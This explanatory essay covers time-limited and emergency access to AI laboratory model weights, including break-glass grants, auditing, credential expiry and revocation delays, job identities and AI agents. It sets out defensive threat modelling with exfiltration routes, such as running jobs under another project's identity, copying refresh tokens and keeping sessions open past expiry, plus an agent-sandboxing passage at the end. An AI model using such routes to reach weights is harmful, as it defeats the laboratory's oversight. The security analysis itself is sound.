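Suppose a storage fault at three in the morning threatens a training run that has taken two months. The engineer on call needs to access the weight storage to save the run, but everyone who could authorise this is asleep. Emergency access lets the engineer in at once and leaves the review until later. Security engineers call this break-glass access, after the pane of glass over a fire alarm.

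No approver reviews an emergency request beforehand, so the log must record more than it would for an ordinary grant. It should include the engineer's reason, every file they opened, every command they ran and the time their access ended. The next day, somebody who wasn't involved should check whether there was an emergency and whether the engineer's actions were related to it.

Hospitals have had to consider how much access an emergency should allow, because a doctor may suddenly need the records of a patient they have never met. HL7's *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1*, a specification from a health-data standards body, describes several possible scopes. The narrowest is a single record, such as one laboratory result. Wider scopes cover a single patient, or several patients during one login session. The widest is a "site mode" that gives all users emergency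 access simultaneously.

An AI laboratory could distinguish in the same way between one checkpoint, one project and the whole cluster. The engineer with the storage fault, for example, might need to repair only one checkpoint. Some emergencies don't require anyone to read the weights. If the security team discovers a theft in progress, it has to stop jobs and cancel grants, and an emergency role could allow only those actions.

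*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a way to enforce such limits on health records. Its software first assesses the evidence of an emergency. This assessment leads to a signed digital token rather than directly to access. The token specifies how long access lasts and which records it covers, limited to the smallest set relevant to the emergency. A separate controller then enforces those limits. At a laboratory, a similar token might open only the damaged checkpoint, for one hour.

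Many organisations keep a few powerful accounts ready for emergencies, with access that never expires. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) calls this approach fundamentally flawed because an attacker who gets into one of these accounts immediately has all of its access. It cites a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used an account with elevated access. The paper proposes emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can be used only to request temporary ones. Several people would have to approve each request, and activating an account would immediately alert the security team. The paper gives no test results for this proposal.

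Requiring several approvers also means that a request made at night can be delayed because one of them is asleep. The laboratory could avoid this by paying a second person to be on call every night. That seems reasonable for the weights, given what they cost, but excessive for most other things.

### When the exception becomes routine

An emergency path is quicker than an ordinary request, so people may start using it when there is no emergency. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. It found that staff used them so often and so widely that they could no longer be considered exceptions. In a single month, 43% of 12,000 healthcare employees in the Central Norway Health Region used emergency access ("broke the glass"), opening the records of 54% of 99,000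 patients.

Checking the log for misuse afterwards was infeasible because it was huge and many staff had picked a ready-made reason or typed something uninformative. The informative reasons, however, showed what work the ordinary permissions had not covered, and Rostad and Edsberg used them as starting points for new requirements that would make the exceptions unnecessary.

Access logs can have too many entries for people to check. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access records in one week, including records of ordinary accesses. At one minute each, checking them all would have taken about 67,000 hours, or a week's work for nearly 1,700 people. Hospitals commonly looked at the logs only after a complaint, or when the patient was famous. *Explanation-Based Auditing* suggests that software could find an innocent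 explanation for most accesses and leave people to examine the rest. At an AI laboratory, a recorded storage fault would help explain why the engineer on call opened a checkpoint at three in the morning, but not why they opened six others.

The hospital findings probably overstate how often researchers would need emergency access to weights. Doctors treat unexpected patients every day, and a delay can harm them, while a researcher who wants an older checkpoint can usually wait until morning. Researchers could still come to use emergency access routinely if ordinary approval is slow. If 300 researchers each used it once a year, the laboratory would have about one case to review every working day, which one person could do properly. Daily use by every researcher would raise that to 300 cases a day.

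### Access first and audit later

Some economists would make the exception the normal way to access most information. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) uses game theory to model a firm whose employees can escalate, meaning they can give themselves more access than they usually have. The firm later audits these escalations and penalises employees who abused them. In the model, the right combination of audits and incentives controls both over-privilege and under-privilege while letting staff respond flexibly to new situations.

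*A Longer Leash*, a Tuck School of Business article about the research, says the idea came from Johnson's month-long study of a large investment bank. It also cites a 2008 study of an investment bank in which 50% to 90% of employees had more access than they needed. Johnson says companies aspire to least privilege, but "in reality it's broken everywhere".

A simplified example shows where the idea would work at an AI laboratory. Suppose the laboratory audits one escalation in 20, recognises any abuse in the escalations it audits, and imposes a penalty, such as dismissal, that an employee would consider as bad as losing $200,000. The expected penalty for abuse is then $10,000. This should be enough to stop someone from reading another team's plans out of curiosity, but it wouldn't stop an employee whom a competitor has offered $1 million for the weights. Auditing every escalation wouldn't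 stop that employee either, because it would raise the expected penalty only to $200,000.

The penalty does not deter an outsider using the researcher's login, because the laboratory would punish the researcher. An audit the following week would also come too late to stop anyone from running the stolen copy.

Zhao and Johnson themselves advise against using escalation for a firm's most sensitive information, according to the Tuck School of Business. An AI laboratory could reasonably try it for job logs, evaluation results and ordinary datasets, where slow approval might otherwise lead people to request broad roles and keep them for years.

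## Ending access on time

If, at 9:00 the next morning, a colleague authorises the researcher to use the two older checkpoints for eight hours, her access should end at 17:00. The access system can end it by removing the permission from the policy, so that her name is no longer there when the storage service checks. Or it can give the credential that carries the permission an expiry time of 17:00.

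Removing a researcher's permission affects every credential she already holds, but only if the service checks the policy each time she asks for a file and the change has reached all of its servers. An expiring credential doesn't depend on a message getting through, because the server compares the expiry time with its own clock. But once the system has issued the credential, its lifetime is hard to shorten.

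AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses both methods. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke a temporary credential before it expires, but AWS checks the credential's permissions every time someone uses it. An administrator can therefore end a researcher's access early by removing those permissions, even though the credential remains valid until it expires.

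### An eight-hour grant in three systems

To compare the checkpoints, the researcher logs in to a research machine, reads the files from cloud storage and starts a small job on the cluster. Her access to each of these three systems ends differently.

She logs in over SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for controlling a remote computer. The access system gives her an SSH certificate, a short signed file that vouches for her key. Miller (2026), in *SSH Certificate Format*, sets out what the file contains. Leaving out the technical fields, hers might look like this:

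```
Accounts:         geometry-research
Valid after:      09:00
Valid before:     17:00
Connecting from:  the research network
```

A server must check the time against this interval when she logs in. At 17:01 a new login fails, even if the access system is offline. This requires the server's clock to be right. Okta's *SSH to ASA Server Fails with Error Certificate Invalid* traces rejected logins to servers whose clocks had drifted, which made valid certificates appear expired or not yet valid. A server whose clock ran an hour slow would accept the researcher's certificate until 18:00.

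The researcher needs a token for the storage service, a string of characters that her software attaches to each request. Tokens often last less than a working day. According to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023), a Google user's access token always lasts one hour. On AWS, a token for a person using a role lasts one hour by default and 12 hours at most. The researcher's software therefore fetches new tokens during the day without notifying her. A one-hour token fetched at 16:40 lasts until 17:40.

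The access system could request a shorter-lived token near the end of the grant. But AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a minimum lifetime of 15 minutes, so if the grant ends at 17:00, a token fetched at 16:55 would still last until 17:10. The laboratory should also remove the permission from the policy at 17:00.

Kubernetes (2026) published one engineer's recommendations for giving people temporary access to a live cluster. In the post's example, a role in the cluster applies to a group and has no end date. A separate program, called an access broker, adds a person to the group and later removes them.

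In the engineer's example, the client certificate, the credential a person shows to the cluster, lasts only 30 minutes. This short lifetime is useful partly because, as Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide* explains, a client certificate contains its holder's group memberships, and nobody can change them while it lasts. If the researcher had an eight-hour certificate issued at 09:00 and the broker removed her from the group at noon, the cluster would still treat her as a member until 17:00. With a 30-minute certificate, it would do so until 12:30 at the latest.

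OpenAI hasn't published how long AccessManager's grants last or how quickly each system reacts when one ends.

### Access that outlasts the grant

The researcher may still have an SSH session open at 17:00. Miller requires servers to check the certificate's dates when deciding on access, but sets no rule for closing open sessions. If she logged in at 16:50 and kept the session open, she could still be working on the machine at midnight.

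Products differ in whether they end an open connection when its credential expires. An answer to the forum question *Does the Ledger API server disconnect sessions that have expired credentials?* explains that the server keeps the connection open. Tailscale, which sells private networking software, normally disconnects a device completely when its key expires. Tailscale's *Let connections continue when node keys expire* describes an experimental feature that lets administrators keep chosen connections open. Disconnecting everyone at once is safer, but it could interrupt a researcher while she is saving her results.

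A laboratory can solve this by routing each session through a gateway that closes it when the grant ends, as the engineer's post for Kubernetes recommends. A timeout for idle sessions is a weaker measure. Teleport, a company that sells access software, recommends disconnecting people after 15 minutes without activity. This protects a researcher who walks away from her laptop, but it wouldn't disconnect a thief who is copying a checkpoint, because the session would still be active.

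Access can also outlast a grant when a bucket is mounted, meaning that it appears as an ordinary folder on the research machine. If the researcher mounted it with her own token, new reads should fail once the token stops working, although parts of files she opened earlier may remain in a local cache. If the machine mounted it under its own identity, she can still read the checkpoints after her grant ends, for as long as she can log in to that machine. A job she started at 16:00 may need the files until the following afternoon, so it needs its own identity and time limit.

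Expiry does not affect copies the researcher has already made. If she saved a checkpoint to her results folder at 10:00, she can still read it there next year. A checkpoint she only loaded also stays in the machine's memory for a while, and if the machine hibernates during that time, it writes the memory to disk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend disabling hibernation on systems that handle algorithmic insights and clearing sensitive data from memory after use.

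### Sessions, days and projects

A laboratory can set a grant to last for a session, a working day or a whole project. Suppose the researcher's project takes 60 days, and she needs the checkpoints on 12 of them for two hours at a time.

| Length of grant | Requests | Hours open | Hours she uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session (2 hours) | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Working day (8 hours) | 12 | 96 | 24 |
| Project (60 days) | 1 | 1,440 | 24 |

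A grant that lasts a single session limits access most tightly, but it works only if the researcher knows when she'll start and isn't interrupted. It suits short, dangerous tasks such as deleting old weights. A grant for one working day is reasonable for reading a checkpoint. For job logs and ordinary datasets, a grant that lasts the whole project probably makes more sense, because repeatedly requesting shorter grants would be more trouble than the reduced exposure is worth.

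A grant of access can last longer than the credentials issued under it. A laboratory might give a researcher a 60-day grant but issue credentials that expire after 30 minutes. Before issuing each new credential, it would check that she is still on the project and using a laptop with current updates. The researcher would request access only once, and a thief who copied one of her credentials could use it for half an hour at most.

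Automatic replacement, however, relies on another credential that can be stolen. Logging in through Google's command-line tool gives the tool an access token and a refresh token. Google Cloud describes the refresh token as long-lived, and the tool uses it to request new access tokens. A thief who copies the refresh token from a laptop can do the same, so the one-hour limit on access tokens then gives little protection. Google Cloud recommends setting a session length for its services to reduce the risk from stolen session cookies, which are small files that keep a browser signed in.

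Renewing the grant itself should require more than a request from a program. The access system could warn the researcher at 16:30 and let her ask for more time by touching her hardware key and confirming her reason. For weights, it could ask the second person to authorise the extension too. The system should also limit renewals, because a researcher who renews an eight-hour grant on each of 250 working days has access for 2,000 hours a year, or 23% of the time. A thief with her login would never have to wait much longer than a weekend for that access.

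### Revoking a grant early

AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* lists reasons to end temporary access before it expires: a security concern, work that finishes early and a change in business requirements. AWS lets both administrators and the person who started the request revoke the access. A laboratory could do the same. If the researcher has her geometry scores by 11:00, she could close the grant herself and end the exposure six hours early.

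Suppose someone steals her laptop at noon, while she is signed in. The security team should disable her login first, then revoke the sessions that are already open and disconnect her from the research machines. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that revoking a role's sessions doesn't affect anyone who assumes the role afterwards, so the thief could open a new session if her login still worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend that the laboratory be able to destroy a stolen laptop's encryption keys remotely, which makes the files on it unreadable.

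If 12 people share the role that reads checkpoints, revoking all of its sessions makes all 12 sign in again. AWS also lets administrators block one person by "source identity", a name that a system can attach to a session when it begins. This name stays the same when the person uses one role to enter another, while the session's ordinary name can change. The team also has to check the bucket's own policy. If that policy grants the researcher access, removing the permission from her role won't keep her out unless someone adds an explicit deny rule.

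A laboratory can do little about some credentials except wait for them to expire. Kubernetes, for example, cannot revoke a single client certificate. An administrator would have to replace the key of the authority that signs all of them, which could make the cluster unavailable. Tenable's *3.1.1 Client certificate authentication should not be used for users* says the inability to revoke these certificates makes them unsuitable for people, who leave organisations and lose credentials.

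SSH certificates are somewhat easier to revoke. Miller recommends that servers have a way to revoke them, such as a list of serial numbers to refuse, but doesn't define one. Linux Identity warns that distributing such a list takes time. If the list takes 20 minutes to reach every server, a certificate with ten minutes left will expire before all the servers have it.

Removing a permission from a policy doesn't take effect immediately either. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a typical delay of two minutes for policy changes, though the delay can be seven minutes or longer. Group changes can take several minutes or even hours, and removing someone from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them. A laboratory may control access through groups because they're easy to manage, but the researcher could then keep her access for an hour or more after 17:00.

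Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured a similar delay. An API key is a string that a program uses to identify itself to an online service. In each of ten trials, Leon, who works for the security company Aikido, deleted a Google API key and kept sending requests until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes and a maximum of nearly 23. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, apparently because the deletion had reached some of Google's servers but not others.

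Aikido sells security products, and ten trials run from outside Google aren't enough to establish the longest possible delay. But the same researcher found that keys for Google's service accounts stopped working in about five seconds, so a large provider can evidently revoke keys faster. Google first declined to change anything, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Until a provider fixes such a delay, a key that a laboratory creates for a ten-minute task and then deletes may keep working for another 23 minutes, giving 33 minutes of access in total.

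### When someone leaves or changes teams

When a researcher with standing access leaves the laboratory, someone has to find and remove every permission she has. If all her grants last only eight hours, any that administrators miss will expire within that time.

A researcher who has seen a database password or a key that belongs to the whole project can still use it after the laboratory closes her account. Google Cloud advises designing projects so that administrators can replace these shared credentials without disrupting work. A laboratory that can't do this may put off replacing a password because a training run depends on it.

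Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a formal departure procedure at the second of their five levels for insights. The laboratory promptly revokes access to systems and buildings, recovers devices, confirms that the employee has returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their remaining obligations. AWS's *Revoke user access* recommends automating the steps for cutting off a compromised user. This would also help with departures, particularly unfriendly ones, where a former employee might use a session left open.

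A transfer is easier to overlook than a departure, because the researcher keeps her laptop and still comes to work. She may also need her old project's files for a few weeks while she hands over to a successor. The laboratory could give her a new grant for the handover, with an end date, and cancel the rest of her access to the old project. At the third level for insights, a change to a compartment's member list takes effect automatically in every connected system. At the fifth level, moves between the most sensitive compartments are rare and require a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period, during which some of what the person knows would presumably go out of date.

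### How much exposure does expiry remove?

Exposure is the number of hours in a given period that each person could reach a sensitive resource, added up across everyone with access. Suppose a laboratory gives 200 researchers standing access to its weights. Each could read the weights at any hour of the year, so the exposure is 200 × 8,760, or 1,752,000 person-hours. If each researcher instead gets 20 eight-hour grants a year, the exposure is 200 × 20 × 8, or 32,000 person-hours, which is 1.8% of the original figure.

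A thief might be able to use a researcher's account only for a moment, for example by tricking her into approving one login that the laboratory cuts off almost at once. If that moment is random, the chance that she has a live grant is also about 1.8%.

A thief who can stay in the account has much better odds. Suppose grants arrive at random at an average rate r, each lasts for a length L, and the thief remains hidden for a time D. The thief can use any grant that begins during the stay, as well as any that began less than L before it and is still open. That makes a window of L + D, in which the researcher receives r(L + D) grants on average. When events arrive at random, the chance of getting none is exp(−r(L + D)), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The thief's chance of finding at least one live grant is therefore:

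```
1 - exp(-r(L + D))
```

With 20 eight-hour grants a year, r is about 0.055 a day and L is a third of a day. If the thief stays for ten days, r(L + D) is 0.055 × 10.33, or about 0.57, and the chance is 43%. The table also shows the effect of cutting grants to one hour while giving the same number.

| Time the thief stays hidden | Chance with eight-hour grants | Chance with one-hour grants |
|---|---|---|
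| A single moment | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 7% | 6% |
| 10 days | 43% | 42% |
| 30 days | 81% | 81% |

Cutting the grants from eight hours to one reduces exposure by seven eighths but barely affects a thief who can wait for the next grant. Shorter grants could even help the thief if they make the researcher request access more often. If she takes 40 four-hour grants a year instead of 20 eight-hour ones, her exposure is still 160 hours, but the thief's chance of finding an active grant within ten days rises from 43% to 67%.

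Shorter access grants limit how much a thief can take. Under a bandwidth cap of 10 megabytes a second, a thief could send out 288 gigabytes of a two-terabyte checkpoint in eight hours, but only 36 gigabytes in one. This works only if the thief can't first copy the file to another machine inside the laboratory and send it out after the grant has ended.

Detecting a thief quickly reduces the risk far more than shortening grants from eight hours to one. If the security team finds the thief after one day instead of 30, the chance of theft falls from 81% to 7%. With standing access, the thief doesn't have to wait, so even quick detection may come too late. Expiring grants make thieves wait in the laboratory's systems before they can take anything, but this helps only if somebody is looking for them.

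Fresh authentication requires a researcher to prove her identity again before a sensitive grant opens. It can stop some thieves no matter how long they wait for a grant. A thief who has stolen her session cookie can use any permission that the access system adds to her account when a colleague approves her request. The system can prevent this by putting the permission in a new credential and issuing it only after she touches her hardware key.

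The new credential should also be hard to use on another computer. Google Cloud's *Token types* distinguishes bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, from bound tokens, which also require proof that the user is the rightful owner. A thief who copied a bound token to another computer would lack that proof. But a bound token doesn't stop malicious software on the researcher's own laptop from using it.

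The percentages in the table depend on several assumptions:

- Grants arrive at random throughout the year. Researchers probably need them in bunches. If the researcher used all 20 on consecutive working days, a thief who arrived at random and stayed for ten days would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. But a thief who knew about her project could choose when to arrive.
- The thief has only one account, and its owner gets 20 grants a year. With five such accounts for a single day, the chance would be 31% instead of 7%. A thief could also look for people who use the weights every day.
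- The thief can't get a request approved. If an approver would accept one, there is no need to wait.
- The laboratory's detection ends all of the thief's access immediately. In practice, revocation takes time, and the thief may have left another way in.
- The thief can use any live grant and needs only one. Fresh authentication or a bandwidth cap would make the real chance of a complete theft lower.

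Since D matters so much, the result depends on how long real intruders stay hidden, which varies widely between measured breaches.

### Limiting what an open grant exposes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several measures that would limit what a thief could find while a grant is open. At their third level for insights, administrators of sensitive systems get just-in-time access tied to a specific reason, such as a repair ticket. The same level includes privilege bracketing, in which people use elevated permissions only for a specific task, time window and set of systems. They do everything else from an ordinary account, and the system records each switch.

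An engineer might have permission to repair the weight storage during an eight-hour shift. If the repair takes ten minutes and the engineer switches to the privileged account only for that time, the elevated permissions are active for about 2% of the shift. If the engineer opened a malicious email attachment from the ordinary account an hour earlier, the malware wouldn't get those permissions then. It could keep running until the engineer switches accounts, so doing the repair from a separate machine would be safer.

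Another measure at the third level is to assemble sensitive data only at run time. A training recipe might consist of a data mixture, a training schedule and some code, each stored separately. The build system combines them when a job starts, then removes the result or restricts access to it when the job ends. A researcher changing the data mixture can then test it without having the whole recipe on her laptop. This wouldn't protect the recipe if she could make the job print its settings in a log she's allowed to read.

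At the fourth level, copies of sensitive data expire too. Each copy becomes inaccessible after a set time, when the project ends, or when the device loses its network connection, so nobody has to remember to delete it. A laboratory could do this by encrypting each copy and keeping the key on a central server. The researcher's laptop would request the key when she opened the file, and the server would stop providing it after 17:00.

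But while the file is open, the researcher could save its contents under another name. At the fourth level, the operating system therefore also tags any file derived from a sensitive one and blocks attempts to save it in an unapproved location. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no test results for these measures. Even if they all work, she could still photograph a short recipe on her screen.

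## Jobs and AI agents that act for a researcher

The mathematics researcher has learned from the two older checkpoints what went wrong, and she now wants to train a corrected model. The run will take 30 days, or 720 hours. If she starts it at 09:00 under an eight-hour grant, her access ends at 17:00 with 712 hours of training left. The job will still need to read training data, save checkpoints and, after a crash, load the latest one.

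Ninety consecutive eight-hour grants would keep the job running, but they would also let the researcher's account read the weights day and night for a month, mostly while she is asleep or working on something else. The laboratory therefore needs to separate the job's access from hers. Good separation matters most when she leaves, when the job restarts, and when the security team has to cut off access during the run.

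### Lending the job a person's credential

The easiest way to give a job access is for the researcher to copy her storage token into the job's settings, along with the longer-lived credential that fetches new tokens. The job can then do anything she can, including things it doesn't need to do, such as editing the code repository. Anyone who can open a shell (a command line) on a machine running the job may be able to copy the credential and do the same.

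If she leaves on day 12 and an administrator closes her account, the job fails the next time it needs a file, so the administrator may be tempted to keep the account open until the run finishes. If the job crashes at night after her login has expired, it can't restart until she wakes up and touches her hardware key. And if someone steals her laptop, the security team can't disable her credentials without stopping the training run.

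Research supercomputers have had to solve a similar problem, because their users run long jobs and connect from hundreds of universities. Isambard-AI is a British supercomputer for AI research, run by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS). BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* describes how a user signs in through a web browser and receives an SSH certificate that lasts 12 hours. Users sign in again each day they use the machine. The certificate gives them access to a separate account for each project they belong to.

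A user with a long task submits it to Slurm, the software that queues and starts jobs, and can then disconnect. The job doesn't need the certificate, so it can continue after the certificate expires. BriCS forbids users from instead leaving a terminal session running on the server with a program such as tmux. Such a session would keep an authenticated connection open indefinitely, and staff may end it without warning.

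No job on Isambard may run for more than 24 hours, according to BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the centre won't relax the limit for anyone. It chose 24 hours to leave time for maintenance and security updates, not to prevent theft. Under the same limit, the researcher would have to split her run into 30 jobs, each starting from the last one's checkpoint. If every restart took 20 minutes, the 29 restarts would add nearly ten hours, or 1.3%, to the run.

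In return, the laboratory could check 29 times that she still works on the project. It would have to build that check into the start of each job. Otherwise she could queue all 30 jobs on the first day, each set to start when the previous one finished, and they might keep running for weeks after she moved to another team.

People who leave their university must also leave Isambard. If the permissions on a former member's files keep the rest of the project out, the project's leader has to ask BriCS to change them. A laboratory can avoid this by making the project, not the researcher, the owner of every checkpoint a job saves.

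The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), an American supercomputing centre, gives departing users more time. When a project leader removes someone, that person has 60 days to retrieve data. If NERSC closes an account for security reasons, access ends at once. Sixty days is reasonable for scientists collecting their own results, but too long for an AI laboratory to let a departing researcher keep downloading model weights.

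### Sharing a service account

A service account belongs to a program or team rather than a person. Suppose 40 training jobs all run under one account called "training", with its password in the secrets store. A researcher can leave without affecting her job, and the job can restart at night without her. But if the security team changes the password to cut off one job, it cuts off the other 39 too. The storage log records that "training" read a checkpoint, but not whose job it was. Anyone who copied the password can also use it long after their own access has ended.

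NERSC has a partial remedy for this. NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* explains that several people can use one collaboration account, but each signs in with a personal password and a one-time code instead of a shared password. A service called sshproxy then issues that person a key to the shared account. The key lasts 24 hours by default, and the centre can link it to the person who asked for it. Commands that people run with the key still come from the shared account.

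The same service issues keys for ordinary accounts. NERSC's users used to make their own SSH keys, which never expired, but the centre no longer allows this, according to NERSC's *Using sshproxy*. Even when the system was new, users needed a justification and authorisation for a key that lasted longer than 24 hours, according to NERSC's *NUG MFA Presentation* (2018). Other centres use similar periods. At ASC, an Austrian centre, certificates last one working day, according to ASC's *step ssh*.

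NERSC's staff found the difficult parts of introducing stronger logins "largely social rather than technical", as they put it in *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*. They credit sshproxy with reducing the burden on users and staff and making the new logins fit scientific work better, although they were judging their own system. One irritating gap remains, which is that neither the server nor the user's software reports that a key has expired, and the user just sees a request for a password. A person can work out what happened, but a script running overnight stops because it can't type in a one-time code.

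### Giving the job its own identity

A workload identity belongs to a running job or service, so the job needs neither a person's credential nor a shared password. It works roughly like this:

1. The cluster starts the job and gives it a signed statement of which job it is.
2. The job sends this statement to a token service.
3. The token service checks the signature, looks up what the job may reach, and issues a token that lasts, say, ten minutes.
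4. The job's software requests another token before that one expires.

A 30-day run would need at least 4,320 ten-minute tokens, too many to renew by hand. Short-lived tokens also make the job dependent on the token service. If the software renews each token halfway through its life, an outage of just over five minutes could stop the job from reading its data. With one-hour tokens, the job could keep reading its data through an outage of nearly 30 minutes, but a thief who copied a token would have longer to use it.

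NERSC does something close to this for programs that control its supercomputers over the internet. NERSC's *Authentication* tells users to create a "client" with its own private key. The program uses the key to get access tokens that last about ten minutes, and a standard software library can renew them automatically. Someone could still steal the stored private key, so NERSC makes the most powerful clients expire soonest.

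At NERSC, a client restricted to low-risk functions lasts 60 days. One that can submit jobs or run any command lasts 48 hours and works from only two ranges of internet addresses. NERSC concedes that the 48-hour limit makes automation difficult, so it extends the period to 30 days for programs that pass a security review. An AI laboratory could likewise offer its researchers longer access in exchange for a closer review of the code. Oak Ridge's computing facility (OLCF) in Tennessee is trying a different system, in which programs submit jobs with tokens that belong to a project. OLCF's *Overview* warns that this system is still an early release and may change without notice.

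If the researcher leaves, a job with its own identity keeps running because it never used her account. This is convenient, but it could leave the laboratory with a month-long job that can read sensitive files and that nobody is responsible for. The system should transfer the job to the project's leader, or stop it at the next checkpoint if nobody accepts it. Restarting the job is also simpler than it would be with a borrowed credential, because the cluster confirms the new copy's identity and nobody has to be woken to sign in.

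The security team can also block one job's access without disturbing the others, although tokens the job already holds may keep working until they expire. The team should stop the job as well, because a job that has loaded the weights into memory can keep using them without a valid token.

### Approving access for one job

A laboratory can go further and attach the grant to a single job. The researcher describes the job when she submits it, and the approver sees something like this:

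```
Job:            geometry-train-7, code version 4f2a
Submitted by:   the researcher
Owner:          the mathematics project
Reads:          the starting checkpoint, the geometry dataset
Writes:         new checkpoints in the folder geometry-train-7
Time limit:     35 days, including restarts
```

The grant opens when the job starts and closes when the job finishes. The extra five days allow for crashes, and the job can restart under the same grant if its code and inputs haven't changed. If someone edits the code, the job needs a new approval. If the researcher leaves, the project's leader must confirm or cancel the grant. Revoking the grant affects only this job.

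The approver can judge whether the files in the request suit its purpose, but can't realistically read thousands of lines of training code. The recorded code version lets investigators see later exactly what ran. If a researcher starts 40 small experiments a day, approving each one separately would be too slow. The laboratory could instead approve a template that fixes the code and the files but lets her vary settings such as the size of the model's learning steps.

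A lab that approves access when a job is submitted still needs to identify which job is requesting a file, and it can do this with workload identities. A lab could reasonably give routine jobs access through workload identities alone and require approval only for jobs that will read the most sensitive weights.

### Whoever can submit a job can use its access

Suppose a thief has stolen the login of an engineer on the speech project. The engineer can't read the mathematics weights, but he can start jobs on the cluster. The mathematics team's jobs run under an identity called math-trainer, which has read access to those weights.

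If the cluster lets engineers choose any identity for their jobs, the thief can write a short job that runs as math-trainer and copies a checkpoint to a folder the engineer can open. The token service confirms that the job runs as math-trainer and issues a token. The storage service accepts the token and provides the file. Both services work correctly. The error happened earlier, when the cluster let someone from the speech project use the mathematics team's identity. The storage log shows only math-trainer, so investigators need the cluster's log to find the engineer's account.

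By default, anyone who can create jobs in a Kubernetes namespace (one section of a cluster) can run them under any service account in that namespace.

Instead of submitting a new job, the thief could get the same access by editing a job already in the queue, changing the script it downloads when it starts, or opening a shell inside it while it runs. Build systems have the same weakness, since they run whatever code an engineer gives them and often hold powerful credentials. OpenAI restricts who can create, open or trigger the automated pipelines that build its research infrastructure, to protect the secrets those pipelines can use.

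A laboratory can limit the damage by giving each project its own identity. Suppose 300 researchers work on 20 projects of 15 people each and, as before, attackers have a 2% chance of taking over any given account in a year, independently of the others. If every job runs as "training", any of the 300 accounts gives access to the mathematics project's weights, and attackers have a 99.8% chance of taking over at least one. If the project has its own identity, math-trainer, that only its 15 members can use, the chance of attackers taking over an account with access falls to 26%.

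Separate identities help only if the cluster checks who may use them. Permission to start jobs should be separate from permission to run them as math-trainer. The cluster should check for the math-trainer permission whenever someone submits a job, edits it or opens a shell inside it, and the script's repository should control who can change the script just as strictly. Kubernetes can run such checks through an admission controller, which inspects each job before the cluster accepts it. OpenAI uses one to limit the privileges and network access of its research jobs.

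The identity itself can also be much narrower than a researcher's role, because a training job does so few things:

| Files | What the job may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Read | First hour |
| Geometry dataset | Read | Whole run |
| Its own checkpoints | Create and read, but not overwrite or delete | Whole run |
| Its own log | Add lines | Whole run |

The starting checkpoint is then open for one hour out of 720, or 0.14% of the run. A thief who gets into the job on day 12 can't read the starting checkpoint from storage, but can still read the newer ones. A faulty job also can't overwrite earlier work.

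These limits don't stop a member of the mathematics project from writing a job that copies the weights to a folder the member can open. If a job can read a restricted file and write to a folder its author can open, the author can effectively read the file. The laboratory could close this gap by making a job's outputs inherit the strictest label among its inputs. Anything the job writes after reading restricted weights would be restricted, and a separate program would release only small results, such as a table of scores, though a file that small could still contain a training recipe.

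### Notebooks and live debugging

A notebook is a document in which a researcher runs code a few lines at a time and sees each result before writing the next line. A notebook running on the cluster is technically a job, but an approver can't review its code in advance because the researcher hasn't written it yet. If the notebook runs as math-trainer, the researcher can do anything math-trainer can for as long as it stays open, and people often leave notebooks open for days.

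A laboratory could run notebooks under the researcher's own identity and close them when her access grant ends. It should save her code automatically first, because losing work would give her good reason to resent the limit. She could use small models and public data for routine exploration, and get an eight-hour grant only when she needs the real weights.

Isambard has a pool of machines for short interactive work such as debugging. BriCS limits how many machines and hours each session can use, and charges more for these sessions than for ordinary jobs. These rules are meant to ration a scarce resource, but a laboratory could use the same kind of time limit to end access. Isambard also disconnects idle SSH sessions, though its documentation explains how to keep them open by sending a regular signal.

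Debugging a job that's already running is harder still. Suppose the model's error rate jumps on day 19 of the researcher's run. A shell inside the job would let her examine the problem, but it would also give her the job's token and the weights in its memory. She could start with the logs, then try to reproduce the fault on a copy of the model with random weights. That might well work for a crash or a memory fault. But this approach wouldn't have explained why her first model got worse at geometry, because a model with random weights can't do geometry at all.

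When a fault appears only in the real model, a second person could approve an hour of shell access, with the system recording every command. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also have the operating system enforce the boundaries between compartments at the fourth of their five levels for insights, so even a privileged user in one compartment couldn't attach a debugger to a program in another. This would stop the speech engineer, but the researcher's access to her own project's job would still depend on the second person's approval.

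### AI agents with a person's permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and uses tools to do it, for example to edit files or submit jobs. As with a notebook, nobody knows beforehand exactly what it will run. The researcher might ask one to compare ten checkpoints on geometry problems while she is in meetings.

Supercomputing centres differ in how much access they give agents. BriCS's *Using AI agents with Isambard* tells users to keep the agent on their own computer and never give it their password, their SSH key or a lasting connection to the supercomputer. The agent suggests commands, and the user reviews and runs each one. NERSC lets users start an agent on the supercomputer with the same permissions as their own. Agents on the European supercomputer LUMI also run commands under the user's personal account, and LUMI's *AI agent guide* makes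 the user responsible for all of those commands.

The BriCS rule keeps credentials away from the agent, but it uses up the time the agent was meant to save. If the agent suggests 200 commands a day and each takes 20 seconds to check and copy, the researcher spends over an hour on them. She may also stop reading them carefully, as Anthropic's testers did when they had to approve one command after another. NERSC warns about the same fatigue and recommends a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and network connections an agent can use. Any program the agent starts should inherit those limits.

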